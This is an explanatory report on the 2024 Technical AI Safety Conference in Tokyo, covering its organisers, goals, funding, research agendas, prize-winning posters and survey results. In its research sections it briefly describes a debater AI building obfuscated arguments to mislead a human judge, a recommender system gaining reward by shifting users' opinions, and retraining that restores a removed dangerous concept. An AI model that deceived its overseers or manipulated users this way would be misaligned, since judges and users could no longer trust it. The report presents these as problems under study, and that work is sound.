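# The Technical AI Safety Conference (TAIS) 2024 in Tokyo

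## Why the conference was held and who organised it

The first Technical AI Safety Conference, or TAIS 2024, was a free series of research talks held on 5 and 6 April 2024 at the Plaza Heisei, a conference centre in the Odaiba district of Tokyo. AI Safety Tokyo, a local seminar group, and Noeon Research, an AI company, ran the conference. Technical AI safety is research on methods for making AI systems behave as intended and for checking that they do, such as detecting a hidden goal inside a neural network. The organisers did not ask for policy work, such as drafting a law that obliges companies to look for hidden goals.

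The fullest account of TAIS 2024 is the organisers' own report, *We ran an AI safety conference in Tokyo. It went really well*, published in July 2024. They describe the conference as small, open and "non-archival", meaning that they published no proceedings, so speakers could still submit the same work to a journal or a bigger conference afterwards.

### The two organisers

Blaine William Rogers, a machine-learning engineer who had worked at the self-driving startup Five, founded AI Safety Tokyo. The introduction page on the group's website (*自己紹介*) lists January 2023 as the founding date, but on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, the group dates its activities from 2022. Rogers put the start three months before an event in March 2023, so the group probably formed around the start of 2023.

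Rogers described the group's first year in *AI Safety Tokyo*, a funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors back charitable projects. When he began, he believed he was the only person in Japan inclined to work on AI safety, though he said he had done only "some light research" on the point. Visa problems kept him from applying for grants, so he paid for everything himself. The group met 47 times that year to discuss a paper or a policy question. Between 4 and 13 people attended each meeting, with an average of 7. In all, 52 people came, 31 of them more than once. They included employees of Google, Amazon and Rakuten and academics from Tokyo universities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, gave a guest lecture.

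AI Safety Tokyo's seminars are in English. The group says so in *勉強会しませんか*, its Japanese invitation to the study group, and refers readers who want sessions in Japanese to another organisation, the AI Alignment Network. Seven people a week meeting in a foreign language was a small base for an international conference, and Rogers needed a partner with money.

That partner was Noeon Research, which describes itself in a profile on the job site TokyoDev as a startup of about 30 people trying to build an AI system "with general capabilities". Unlike a chatbot, the software turns a problem stated in ordinary language into a formal description, a graph of typed concepts and relations. It then translates the graph into input for a solver, a program that searches for answers satisfying exact constraints. The company says a person can inspect and reverse each step, and presents this as its contribution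 to safety. It adds, "We don't turn our noses up at AI safety research".

A second recruiting profile, Japan Dev's *Noeon Research*, gives 2020 as the founding year. Its text gives Tokyo as the headquarters, but the table underneath lists London. Both profiles date from well after the conference, and the product may have been different in 2024.

TAIS 2024 is better understood as the work of one small circle of people, with a community group's name and a company's budget, than as a joint venture between two institutions. AI Safety Tokyo's member list includes Noeon's chief executive, Andrei Krutikov, and gives Rogers as Noeon's research communications officer and Kaitlan Melone as its operations and talent acquisition liaison. The list is undated, so it doesn't show who was on Noeon's payroll in April 2024. But the organisers' event page for the 2026 conference, *Technical AI Safety (TAIS)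 Conference 2026*, still gave Noeon as the affiliation of both Rogers and Krutikov.

### The 2023 precedent

Tokyo had already hosted a conference on AI alignment, the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intended. Conjecture, a London AI safety company, and Araya, a Tokyo AI and neuroscience company, ran the Japan AI Alignment Conference (JAC2023) on 11 and 12 March 2023. They wanted to explain the problem of controlling advanced AI to Japanese researchers and interest them in working on it. They also hoped the Western guests would encounter different ideas about safety. They planned for 30 to 40 people, and 65 took part: 21 from the West, 27 from Japan and 17 online.

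Conjecture surveyed the participants afterwards, and 91% of those who answered would recommend the conference to a friend. Nearly all the Japanese respondents thought they now knew more about alignment. The Western participants gave lower ratings, and one got nothing out of the conference, although some enjoyed talking to each other at length. The lower ratings are unsurprising, since the programme began with the basics, which people already working on alignment do not need, and went deeper as the weekend went on.

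Conjecture was unsure whether to hold another such event. In their report, the organisers of TAIS 2024 recall feedback that JAC2023 had been of little use to people who already knew the subject. They too wanted to reach newcomers, but because of this feedback they thought it important that "even our most experienced attendees got something out of the conference". They do not tie this aim to any particular decision about the programme, but the format fits it. JAC2023 combined introductory talks with small-group workshops, whereas TAIS 2024 was a lecture series in which researchers presented their own work, so newcomers could see how specialists argue and specialists might hear results that were new to them.

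That choice was risky because a talk that interests an expert can be too hard for a beginner to follow. Conjecture had found that some participants struggled with alignment ideas even at an introductory event, and it attributed this to differences in language and in "ontology", the basic categories people use to think about a subject.

### Four goals

The organisers gave four goals for the conference. In plain words, they wanted to:

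1. show Japanese researchers who were new to the field how people actually do technical safety research;
2. let established safety researchers share ideas with one another;
3. win a good international reputation for AI Safety Tokyo and Noeon Research;
4. establish a "Schelling conference" for people who work in technical safety.

A Schelling conference is one that researchers attend because they expect the others in their field to be there. The idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked people where they would go to meet a friend in New York if the two had no way of agreeing on a place. Many picked the information booth at Grand Central Station because they expected the other person to think of it too. Similarly, a researcher who can afford only one long trip a year goes to the conference where she expects to find her peers. No conference can have this status in its first year,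 because nobody has had time to form the expectation, so the most that TAIS 2024 could do was to make a second one worth attending.

The organisers said openly that they wanted a good reputation, and the conference's prominence helped Rogers raise money before it opened. Austin Chen donated to Rogers's AI Safety Tokyo proposal on Manifund and gave that prominence as one reason, since Dan Hendrycks and Ryan Kidd, two safety researchers who helped distribute Manifund's money, were both going.

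The list of goals dates from July 2024, three months after the event. The announcement and the call for submissions give only the aim of bringing specialists together to share their research. The organisers may well have had all four goals from the start, and the lesson they drew from JAC2023 suggests that they had at least the first. But they wrote the goals down after they knew how the conference had gone, and they also judged whether they had met them.

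### From announcement to event

Rogers, who signs his posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for safety research, with only his first name, announced the conference on 6 November 2023 in *Announcing TAIS 2024* (Blaine, 2023). He invited readers to a free one-day event on 5 April, limited to 150 people, and listed eight topics. They included familiar lines of safety research, such as mechanistic interpretability, which examines the internals of trained neural networks to see how they compute, and scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors. He also listed agent foundations, the theory of what it is for a system to pursue goals, and the analysis of the incentives a system's design creates for it. The other four topics were singular learning theory, argumentation, "emergent agentic phenomena" (goal-directed behaviour that nobody designed) and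 the application of statistical physics to computation.

Why Tokyo? Blaine argued that the city would give visitors access to Japanese specialists who are "often overlooked outside of Japan", and he listed their subjects:

- singular learning theory, a mathematical account, due largely to Sumio Watanabe, of how models learn when many different internal settings produce the same behaviour;
- collective and emergent behaviour, meaning what groups of simple parts do together that no part does alone;
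- artificial life, which studies lifelike processes by building them, often in software;
- consciousness.

He gave no evidence that outsiders neglected this work. The claim is weak for singular learning theory, which Timaeus, a research group outside Japan, was already applying to modern neural networks by the time of the conference. Two of its members came to Tokyo to speak about their research. The claim is stronger for artificial life, a field in which Rogers had been making contacts among Japanese academics. His call for papers, *Last call for submissions for TAIS 2024!*, particularly encouraged artificial-life researchers "who would not otherwise have considered submitting", which suggests that he did not expect them to take part without encouragement.

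The announcement said the Japanese researchers had something to teach the visitors, while the later list of goals treated them as newcomers whom the visitors would show how AI safety research is done. Both can be true, since a person may know a great deal about artificial life and have never read a paper on AI safety. But the organisers did not turn their most distinctive argument for Tokyo, that visitors could learn from Japanese researchers, into a goal against which to measure the result. They also had a practical reason to choose Tokyo, because Rogers lived there. In his AI Safety Tokyo proposal, he counted being physically in Japan, and able to knock on doors and invite people to lunch, among his main qualifications.

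Researchers had until 31 January 2024, a little under three months from the announcement, to submit a paper or an extended abstract. The organisers promised decisions by 29 February, which would leave authors from abroad five weeks to arrange a trip to Japan, a tight but possible schedule. The timetable in the call still listed only 5 April, but the conference ran for two days. The organisers gave no reason for the extra day, although they would have had trouble fitting their 18 talks into one.

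### Money and partners

Noeon Research paid for the travel and accommodation of authors whose presentations the organisers accepted, according to *Last call for submissions for TAIS 2024!*. This was a substantial offer for a free conference a long flight away from most safety researchers. By contrast, a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund, had covered the costs of JAC2023. Noeon was the only sponsor named in the November announcement, but AI Safety Tokyo's later event page, *TAIS 2024*, also lists Reaktor Japan, the local arm of a software consultancy. Neither the total budget nor the size of either contribution is public. The organisers looked into simultaneous interpretation into Japanese but decided they could not afford it.

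On the same page, AI Safety Tokyo thanks EA Japan for translation. EA Japan is the national group for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. The organisers had their website, press releases and official messages translated into Japanese, but it is unclear whether EA Japan did all of the translation.

In their report, the organisers also name the AI Alignment Network and the AI Industry Foundation as collaborators, but do not say what either did for the conference. The AI Alignment Network, or ALIGN, is a Japanese organisation that grew out of JAC2023. Its chair, Takahashi (2024), described its work in a slide presentation as research, community building and outreach. Its co-founder Ryota Kanai is the chief executive of Araya, which directly links the hosts of the 2023 conference to a partner of the 2024 one.

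The AI Industry Foundation taught business people about generative AI. AI Safety Tokyo helped it run 14 seminars for 31 people, and Rogers later called the foundation "short-lived". The notice for one of its events, *Japan's AI Frontier* in July 2024, lists Kaitlan Melone as one of the two hosts. Reaktor Japan and EA Japan also each had someone on AI Safety Tokyo's member list. Much of the partners' backing came through people who already knew one another from the seminars, so institutional support was less broad than the list of partners suggests.

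No source records who first had the idea for the conference. When a commenter on Manifund asked how much of the group's first-year success was due to Rogers himself, Rogers replied that nearly all of it was, including the existence of TAIS 2024. Luis Costigan, the founder of EA Japan, vouched for the answer and mentioned that Rogers was a friend.

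## What was presented

The lectures were in English and took place in the International Conference Hall of the Plaza Heisei. There was also a poster session. In *We ran an AI safety conference in Tokyo. It went really well*, the organisers count 18 talks but 19 speakers, probably because Jesse Hoogland and Stan van Wingerden, whom they list together, shared a talk. They name nine of the speakers:

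| Speaker | Affiliation at the time |
|---|---|
| Hoagy Cunningham | Anthropic, an AI developer |
| Noah Y. Siegel | DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory |
| Manuel Baltieri | Araya, the Tokyo company that co-hosted JAC2023 |
| Dan Hendrycks | Center for AI Safety (CAIS) |
| Scott Emmons | Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), at Berkeley |
| Ryan Kidd | ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), a training programme |
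| James Fox | London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) |
| Jesse Hoogland and Stan van Wingerden | Timaeus |

Ryan Kidd spoke for half an hour on the first morning, about field-building rather than technical research. His talk was called "Insights from two years of AI safety field-building at MATS", according to a copy of the conference's agenda page in Longterm Wiki's *Ryan Kidd*. In the abstract, he promised lessons on how to select and train new safety researchers. MATS had by then run five programmes, with 213 scholars and 47 mentors.

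The organisers sorted the talks into six research agendas under three main headings. Mechanistic interpretability included developmental interpretability, agent foundations included causal incentives and artificial life, and scalable oversight had no subheadings. The organisers did not say in their report which talk belonged to which agenda, so a speaker's published work is the best guide to their agenda, though not to what they said in Tokyo. Siegel, Hendrycks and Emmons could each fit more than one agenda, and Kidd's talk fits none.

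### Mechanistic interpretability

A neural network's internal rules come from training rather than from engineers. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good. Nobody knows in advance what any one number will do, so researchers have to work the rules out from the finished network.

One obstacle is that a network can store more concepts than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and must represent three concepts. Training can give each concept its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two. When one concept is present, its direction identifies it, although neither neuron stands for any concept by itself. When all three are equally present, the directions cancel out and the information is lost. Superposition therefore works only if few concepts are present at a time.

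Sparse autoencoders exploit this. A researcher who uses one goes through four steps:

1. Run the network on many inputs and record the activity of one layer.
2. Train a second network to turn each recording into a longer list of numbers and then rebuild the recording from the list, with a penalty that pushes most of the numbers to zero.
3. Find the inputs that make a given number large, and guess from them which concept it tracks.
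4. Change that number, feed the altered activity back into the original network, and see whether its behaviour changes as the guess predicts.

In the two-neuron example, the longer list would have three entries, one for each concept. Without the fourth step, a researcher has found only a correlation.

Cunningham's work belongs under this agenda because he helped develop the method. In 2024 Anthropic used it on its commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet and found features related to lying, power-seeking and security flaws in code. Anthropic cautioned that a model can represent lying without lying. In January 2025 a large group of researchers, including Hoogland, was still listing the field's unsolved problems.

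### Developmental interpretability

Hoogland and van Wingerden's agenda is to study a network while it learns. Hoogland (2024) argued in a talk two months before the conference, *Probing the Developmental Landscape of Neural Networks*, that networks develop in distinct stages, much as an embryo's cells start out able to become anything and later take on fixed roles. If so, researchers could look for the moment when a new ability forms instead of searching the finished network for it.

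The mathematics comes from Watanabe's singular learning theory. Its central idea is that whether learning finds a good solution depends partly on how many nearby settings of the network's numbers work almost as well. For example, two tiny models could each have two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*, between −1 and 1, and a correct output that is always zero.

- The first model outputs *a* × *b* × *x*. It is perfect whenever *a* or *b* is zero, and its average error is *a*²*b*².
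- The second outputs *a* × *x* + *b* × *y*, where *x* and *y* are unrelated inputs. It is perfect only when *a* and *b* are both zero, and its average error is *a*² + *b*².

Although both models have two adjustable numbers, the first has far more settings that come close to a perfect solution. About 33% of all its settings give an error below 0.01, compared with fewer than 1% for the second model. For errors below 0.0001, the shares are about 5.6% and 0.008%.

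The "learning coefficient" λ measures how fast this room shrinks as the error limit ε gets smaller. The share of acceptable settings falls roughly in proportion to ε^λ. λ is 1/2 for the first model (where the share also includes a slowly changing factor) and 1 for the second. A solution with a low λ is simple in the sense that matters for learning.

Watanabe showed that, with *n* training examples, a learner that weighs every possible setting by its fit to the data will tend to favour the solution with the lowest value of

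*n* × error + λ × log *n*.

Suppose a crude solution has an error of 0.10 and a λ of 1, while a better one has an error of 0.05 and a λ of 5. The lower score wins. With 100 examples, the crude solution wins with a score of about 15 to the better one's 28. With 1,000 examples, the better solution wins with about 85 to the crude one's 107. Timaeus is betting that something similar happens during ordinary training. This is uncertain because engineers train a network by starting from one setting and improving it in small steps, rather than by weighing every setting.

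To test the idea, researchers save copies of a network throughout training. They change each copy's weights slightly and measure how quickly its error rises, which gives an estimate of λ near those weights. A sharp change in the estimate suggests a new stage, and they then check what the network has learned to do. In its February 2024 progress report, *Timaeus's First Four Months*, the group expected enough important structure to form in distinct stages to make the approach viable, though it did not expect all structure to form that way.

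The work has since moved from finding stages to finding parts of models. In *38.2*, a podcast interview, Filan (2024) and Hoogland discussed a refined version of the coefficient, which had helped to find a new circuit (a group of components that together do one job) in language models. By December 2025 Timaeus was also using the theory to trace a model's behaviour to its training data, and had begun trying to shape what a model learns by controlling that data.

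### Scalable oversight

Researchers on scalable oversight mostly judge a system's output, rather than looking inside it as interpretability researchers do, and they have to judge work that is too hard for them. Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, gives the example of an AI that writes a long report on public policy or a scientific experiment. A person who does not understand the science cannot tell whether the report is correct, so they cannot reward the AI for getting it right.

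One proposed method is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a human judges. Suppose the debaters give different totals for 1,024 receipts, and the judge has time to read only one. The judge asks each debater for the subtotals of the first and second halves. Since their totals differ, they must disagree about at least one half, and the judge repeats the question for that half. After ten rounds they disagree about a single receipt, which the judge reads to find out who was lying.

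*Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* described the general hope that every answer people rely on should ultimately rest on something a human has fully understood. Receipts make this look easier than it is, because an error in a sum is always in a particular place. In other subjects, a dishonest debater may build what researchers call an obfuscated argument, a long argument that is wrong somewhere, but the honest debater cannot find where. Irving, who helped originate debate as a safety method, has complained that later oversight experiments were too small or weak to detect this problem, so their good results do not show that debate avoids it.

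By 2025 researchers had sketched how debate could support a "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe to use. The argument depends on four claims: the AI has become good at debating, being good at debating makes it mostly honest, it stays honest once in use, and its users can tolerate some errors. Obfuscated arguments could undermine the second claim. The sketch also listed open research problems that remained before debate could be a working safeguard.

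None of the nine named speakers clearly belongs to this agenda alone.

### Agent foundations, causal incentives and artificial life

Agent foundations is the most theoretical of the six agendas. Its researchers mostly propose a definition of an agent, try it on simple cases and prove what follows from it.

One definition from causal research is that an agent is a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. As most people would expect, this includes a rat that turns left for cheese, since it will learn to turn right if an experimenter moves the cheese, but excludes a river that bends left whatever lies downstream. The hard cases are systems such as chatbots, because people already disagree about whether they are agents before applying any test.

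Fox works on causal incentives and is a member of the Causal Incentives Working Group. Everitt, Hammond, Fox and their colleagues argue that causality is the right tool because ideas such as influence, intention and manipulation all concern cause and effect.

A system might choose posts for a social media user and earn reward for clicks. An analyst draws a diagram with boxes for the system's choice, the user's opinions and clicks. Arrows run from the choice to clicks, because people click on what they see, from the choice to opinions, because posts can change minds, and from opinions to clicks. The analyst then looks for routes from the choice to the reward. One passes through the user's opinions, so the system can gain by changing them, even though nobody asked it to. A designer could remove this incentive by rewarding the system for the clicks it would have got if the user's opinions had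 stayed the same.

A designer can use the diagram to spot the problem before building anything, but the diagram has to be right, because a missing arrow can hide a bad incentive. For four kinds of incentive, members of the group have proved rules that give the correct answer for any diagram with a single decision. In 2024 Richens and Everitt, two other members, proved that an agent needs a causal model of its surroundings to cope reliably when those surroundings change. That would mean causal diagrams are more than a convenience for the analyst, because they describe something that capable agents must contain in some form.

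Artificial life, or ALIFE, studies agency by starting with simple parts instead of a definition. The best-known example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. A certain pattern of five cells travels diagonally across the grid, one square every four steps, although none of the rules is about movement. A safety researcher might ask whether goals could appear in the same way in a large network or a group of interacting AI systems, without anyone designing them in.

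Baltieri, the only one of the nine from an organisation in Japan, has interests that include artificial life and theories of agency. The notice for a talk called *AI would be a lot less alarming if we understood agents* mentions a similar talk at the 2023 artificial life conference, ALIFE, which aimed to get researchers who study agency in biology interested in alignment.

### From submissions to posters

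The organisers invited most of the speakers, but they also received 25 submissions and judged 19 of them relevant. They offered talks for 5 of these and poster places for the other 14. If all 5 became talks, invited speakers gave the other 13. Relevance is the only criterion the organisers mention, so acceptance is weak evidence of the work's quality.

Only 7 of the 14 posters appeared, 5 with a presenter in the room and 2 without. The organisers do not explain why half dropped out. Short notice may have been one cause and money another, since it was unclear whether Noeon's offer to pay for travel covered poster presenters. With five presenters, the session gave newcomers few chances to question researchers about work in progress.

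Two of the seven posters shared the prize for best poster, so winning does not mean they beat a strong field. But both are based on full papers about what happens inside language models or similar networks.

### Removing a concept from a language model

Fazl Barez (the organisers misspell his name as "Berez") won for *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, a 2024 paper by Michelle Lo, Shay Cohen and Barez. If engineers could find the neurons that hold a dangerous concept, deleting them might make the model safer. The paper examines whether the concept would come back with further training.

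The researchers worked with three language models, DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2, and chose a harmless concept, the names of places. They first trained each model to pick out names in text. They then ranked its neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other words, and disabled the top half by setting their weights to zero. Finally, they retrained the model and tracked where the concept reappeared.

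DistilBERT recovered quickly from pruning. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more of the names and raises fewer false alarms, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. It was back at 0.915 after two passes through the training data and 0.928 after eight. The concept had moved to earlier layers of the network, often into neurons that had previously responded to related words. Those neurons then held a mixture of old and new meanings, which would make them harder for interpretability researchers to understand.

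When Lo and colleagues disabled the same number of neurons at random in DistilGPT2, the score fell from 0.443 to 0.219, a larger drop than after targeted pruning. It recovered more slowly, reaching 0.330 after two passes and slightly exceeding its original value after eight. They conclude that fast recovery is specific to removing concept neurons. But the model also had more to recover from after random pruning, and it is odd that removing the neurons supposedly most important to the concept lowered the score less.

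The retraining examples also contained place names, so the experiment shows that a model can quickly relearn a deleted concept from examples, not that the concept returns by itself. Relearning is still a serious problem for models whose weights anyone can download, because a user can retrain the model to restore a dangerous concept.

### A map inside a maze-solving network

Alex Spies won an award for a poster made with eleven others. *The research team of JSPS International Research Fellow SPIES Alex, Prof. INOUE* (2024), a notice from Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII), dates the award to 6 April and lists Katsumi Inoue, a professor there, among the winners. In this case the conference brought together safety research from abroad and a Japanese institution, although the collaboration began before the conference.

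The team asked whether a transformer, the type of network behind modern chatbots, builds an internal map when it learns to solve mazes. A chatbot is too large to examine fully, so they trained small transformers on mazes written out as text. Each text listed which squares were connected, in random order, then the start, the goal and the shortest path. The network had to produce the path one square at a time. *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies et al., 2023), the paper behind the poster, concentrates on two models. "Jirpy", with 9.6 million adjustable numbers, learned from mazes with forks. "Hallway", with 1.2 million, learned from mazes without forks, where it only had to follow a corridor.

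To look for a map, the team recorded jirpy's internal activity after it had processed the whole maze but before it began its answer. They trained a linear probe for each possible wall. A probe multiplies each number in the activity by a fixed weight, adds the results and predicts a wall if the sum exceeds 0.5. The probes could reconstruct nearly the whole maze from the activity at the second of jirpy's twelve layers. The team found no clear map when they probed hallway.

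Jirpy was also much better at forked mazes. On a six-by-six grid, it gave exactly the right path 82.4% of the time, compared with 24.2% for hallway, which usually reached the goal but often went through walls. Jirpy's map became more accurate during the periods of training when its performance improved most.

The average accuracy of the probes for the map is raised by the outer walls, which are always present, so probes get them right without reading anything from the network. Jirpy's ability was also narrow. On seven-by-seven grids, it found exactly the right path less than 30% of the time. The main gap in the evidence was that a probe shows only that the information is there, and the network might not use it. *Structured Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, the poster by Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, listed this as the first question for future work.

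Eight months after the conference, *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) answered this question for two new, larger models, which solved 96.6% and 94.3% of their mazes. The team used sparse autoencoders instead of probes and found entries that tracked individual connections between squares. When they switched such an entry on or off, the model could change its path as if it were in a different maze, so the map was part of how these models chose a route. Switching a connection on worked better than switching one off. The team did not repeat the test on jirpy.

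The follow-up also suggests why earlier attempts to edit such maps failed. One of the new models stored each connection as a combination of two entries, one specific to that connection and one shared by all connections. Pushing the network along the single direction found by a probe would also have disturbed the shared entry.

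## Who came and whether the organisers met their goals

The organisers counted 105 people at the Plaza Heisei, including 19 speakers and 86 others. Entry was free, but attendance was below the limit of 150 that Blaine had set in the announcement.

About 400 people opened the livestream, but no more than 18 watched at the same time, so most must have stayed for only a talk or two, or a few minutes. The time difference probably discouraged some viewers, since a nine-to-five day in Tokyo runs from one to nine in the morning in London. The organisers later put recordings of "the conference talks" on their YouTube channel. They didn't mention any exceptions, so the set may be complete.

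In *We ran an AI safety conference in Tokyo*, the organisers judged that they had "certainly achieved" the first three of their goals and that the fourth "remains to be seen". They based this mainly on a survey of in-person attendees. No attendee or journalist seems to have published an independent account in English or Japanese, so there is little to check the survey against.

### How far to trust the survey

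The organisers received 68 responses and reported a response rate of 58%, but 68 out of 105 attendees is 65%. The lower figure would be right if they had sent the form to about 117 people, perhaps including some who registered but didn't attend.

Either rate is respectable for a voluntary form, but the organisers warned that respondents might not be typical. People who enjoyed a conference are more willing to spend ten minutes on its feedback form. Fifteen of the 19 speakers replied (79%). If the 68 responses include theirs, only 53 of the other 86 attendees replied (62%).

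Some respondents also had reasons to be polite, since admission was free and Noeon had offered to cover some presenters' travel. The organisers could compare people's answers with their publication records, so they either asked about publications on the form or knew who had written each response.

### Newcomers and Japanese researchers

Twenty-six respondents described themselves as new to AI safety. They had no more trouble understanding the talks than people who worked for safety organisations or had published safety research, and they were about as likely to have met a new collaborator. Only newcomers gave a neutral satisfaction rating, but they were also the most likely to be highly satisfied.

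This is good news for a programme of research talks, which could easily have been too difficult for beginners. But someone new to AI safety may already know a lot about AI, and a machine-learning engineer might follow a talk on sparse autoencoders without much difficulty. People also rated their own understanding, and beginners may not notice what they have missed.

The label "new" was also imprecise. Five of the 26 newcomers called themselves part of the AI safety community, three worked for an AI safety organisation and one had published research in the field. Depending on how much these groups overlap, 17 to 21 newcomers had none of these ties.

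The groups were also small, at 26 and 20 people. If newcomers and employees of safety organisations were each 50% likely to find the talks hard, chance alone would put the two groups at least 20 percentage points apart nearly one time in five. A survey of this size could detect newcomers struggling far more than employees, but it could easily miss a moderate difference.

The organisers specifically wanted to reach Japanese researchers who were new to the field, and only 20% of attendees were native Japanese speakers. If that figure comes from the survey, as the others do, it means about 14 of the 68 respondents. The organisers did not publish how many people were both new to AI safety and native Japanese speakers. Since 26 respondents were newcomers, the number could be anything from 0 to 14.

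If "Japanese researchers" is read more generously to include foreigners who work in Japan, the organisers came much closer to their first goal. Most attendees lived in Japan, although most were not Japanese nationals, and a foreign postdoc at the University of Tokyo who takes up safety research adds as much to the field in Japan as a Japanese colleague does. But the organisers had also promised visitors access to overlooked specialists, many of whom would be native speakers of Japanese.

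#### Language

The organisers had worried that Japanese attendees would struggle to follow an English-language conference. About 80% of attendees spoke technical English. The rest found the talks harder to understand but were about as satisfied with the event as everyone else.

The organisers' explanation is that people who got little from the talks made up for it by networking. This is plausible, because about 45% of attendees spoke at least conversational Japanese. Only 20% were native speakers, so around a quarter had learned the language and could talk to both native speakers and people who spoke no Japanese. The organisers also had the impression that most attendees wanted to meet new people instead of staying with the friends they came with, and thought this did a lot to bring newcomers and established researchers together.

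If the explanation is right, though, it weakens the case that the organisers met their first goal, which was to demonstrate how people do safety research. The talks were the main demonstration, and an attendee who couldn't follow them but enjoyed the coffee breaks would count as satisfied without having seen much of it. Simultaneous interpretation might have helped, but the organisers found it too expensive.

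#### Why so few Japanese speakers came

The organisers had advertised in both languages and written directly to many Japanese universities and media outlets. They offered two explanations for the low share of native speakers:

- Japanese speakers who would not have enjoyed a conference in English may have stayed away.
- AI safety may be so much more popular in the West that Japan's foreign residents, about 2% of the population, include more interested people than the other 98%.

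People who knew the Japanese field described something close to the second. Takahashi (2024), in *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan*, told an audience less than three months after the conference that Japan had paid relatively little attention to the long-term risks of AI and had few alignment researchers. Later that year, Ryan Kidd, who had spoken at TAIS 2024, said in a discussion after his online talk to the AI Alignment Network that his training programme, MATS, had no scholars from Japan. His host, Ryuichi Maruyama, agreed that few people in Japan were highly interested in alignment.

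Even so, the first explanation probably accounts for part of the shortfall. According to Takahashi, the network had about 100 active members in its online workspace by the end of June 2024, nearly as many people as attended TAIS 2024. It was also about to launch what he called the first introductory course on alignment in Japanese. So there was some demand for AI safety material in Japanese, and a conference in English was poorly suited to meet it.

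The organisers' contacts may also have affected who came. AI Safety Tokyo held its seminars in English, and the best-known blogs to mention the conference were in English. A group that recruits through those channels will tend to attract mostly English speakers, whatever language its posters are in.

### Established researchers

The organisers have better evidence on their second goal, which was for established safety researchers to share ideas. They asked the speakers whether taking part had been worth the effort of preparing, and worth giving up whatever else they could have done with the time. Of the 15 who replied, 13 said yes to both.

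The organisers pointed out that a speaker who regretted the trip might not want to spend more time on a survey about it. They therefore counted the four speakers who did not reply as if they had said no, and concluded that "at least 70%" still found the trip worthwhile. The correct figure is 13 out of 19, or 68%, which is still a good result on such a harsh assumption, especially for researchers who had flown to Japan.

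Every respondent, including the speakers, also reported learning something new. This is easy to achieve at a two-day conference, since a single conversation could be enough. But the specialists at JAC2023 had complained of getting little from the programme, and if TAIS had repeated that mistake, at least a few respondents would probably have said they learned nothing.

The organisers had expected prestigious speakers to benefit less, but found no such trend. However, participants with a high h-index, the organisers' measure of prestige, were much less likely to report a new research collaborator. The h-index is the largest number *h* for which a researcher has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each, so someone whose four papers have 50, 20, 6 and 2 citations has an h-index of 3.

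That doesn't necessarily mean they got little from the conference. A well-known researcher usually has more offers of collaboration than free time, while a doctoral student may have travelled a long way to find a collaborator. Speakers as a group were slightly more likely than other attendees to report finding one, so the less senior speakers may have been the most likely to do so.

Of the 105 attendees, 68 answered the survey, and 45% of those (about 31 people) said they had met a new research collaborator. The organisers had hoped for more. If none of the 37 people who did not reply found a collaborator, the share of all attendees falls to about 29%. The true share is probably between the two figures, because some of those 37 must have found one too.

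Meeting a collaborator does not mean that a joint paper will follow. The organisers said it was too early to know whether any good research would result, and they have not published a follow-up. At least one attendee, Kidd, did make a new contact. He had never been to Japan before TAIS 2024, where he met representatives of the AI Alignment Network, and soon afterwards he gave the network his talk on how to build up the field. He told them he had "a fantastic time" at the conference, but he was thanking Japanese hosts for an invitation, so this new contact is better evidence of the conference's value than his compliment.

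Sixty per cent of respondents wanted more structured networking at another conference, 40% wanted more unstructured networking, and 30% wanted more lectures. (They could choose more than one.) One wrote that "by far the most useful part was the conversations and the people". Another thought an extra day or two, with more time for informal meetings, would have led to more collaborations.

The organisers built the two days around 18 talks, but attendees valued the time between talks at least as much. This makes the format look less well chosen, though it doesn't count against the second goal, because researchers can share ideas as well in conversation as in a talk.

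### Reputation

The organisers were as confident about the third goal, a good international reputation for AI Safety Tokyo and Noeon Research, as about the first two, but they have much less evidence for it. They published no survey question about what people thought of either organisation. Satisfied attendees presumably think well of their hosts, but an international reputation depends mostly on people who did not attend.

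Some of those people had certainly heard of the conference. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, recommended it to his readers four days before it opened and expressed some surprise that Japan had an AI safety community. The organisers evidently thought his recommendation had reached people, since they wrote near the top of their report, "You may have heard of us through ACX". The day before the conference began, Zvi Mowshowitz told readers of his weekly survey of AI news that they could attend online, that "some clearly legit people" would be speaking and that a few of the talks might interest him (*AI #58*, 2024).

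Both notices are evidence that the conference received publicity, but neither writer could know whether it would be good. Mowshowitz vouched for the speakers, whose reputations did not depend on the organisers. If anything, AI Safety Tokyo and Noeon benefited from the speakers' prestige.

Later evidence is more useful, though most of it comes from Rogers. After the second conference, he wrote in an update to his funding proposal, *AI Safety Tokyo*, that the two events had connected researchers at Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body, and at several Japanese universities with people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Oxford and Cambridge. Researchers passing through Tokyo regularly emailed the group. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, had mentioned AI Safety Tokyo on its website as the kind of project it would like to support, but had never funded the group. Rogers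 was looking for sponsors when he wrote this, so he had reason to present the group favourably.

In his next notice, in *Open Thread 370* in early 2025, Alexander referred to "this year's Tokyo AI Safety conference" as though his readers would already know of it, which is a small independent sign that the conference had become known.

### Becoming a Schelling conference

The organisers left open whether they had met their fourth goal, because only later conferences could show this. In July 2024, their only evidence was people's stated intentions.

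Most respondents said they would come to a 2025 conference. Others wanted to but were unsure about the location, the expense or "the cost of jet lag". The organisers guessed that almost everyone would return "if it was sufficiently convenient". That is a weak sign that TAIS met its goal of becoming a Schelling conference, because researchers attend such a conference even when it is inconvenient, knowing that everyone else will be there.

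Two more conferences have followed.

| Year | Place | Length | Capacity | Programme |
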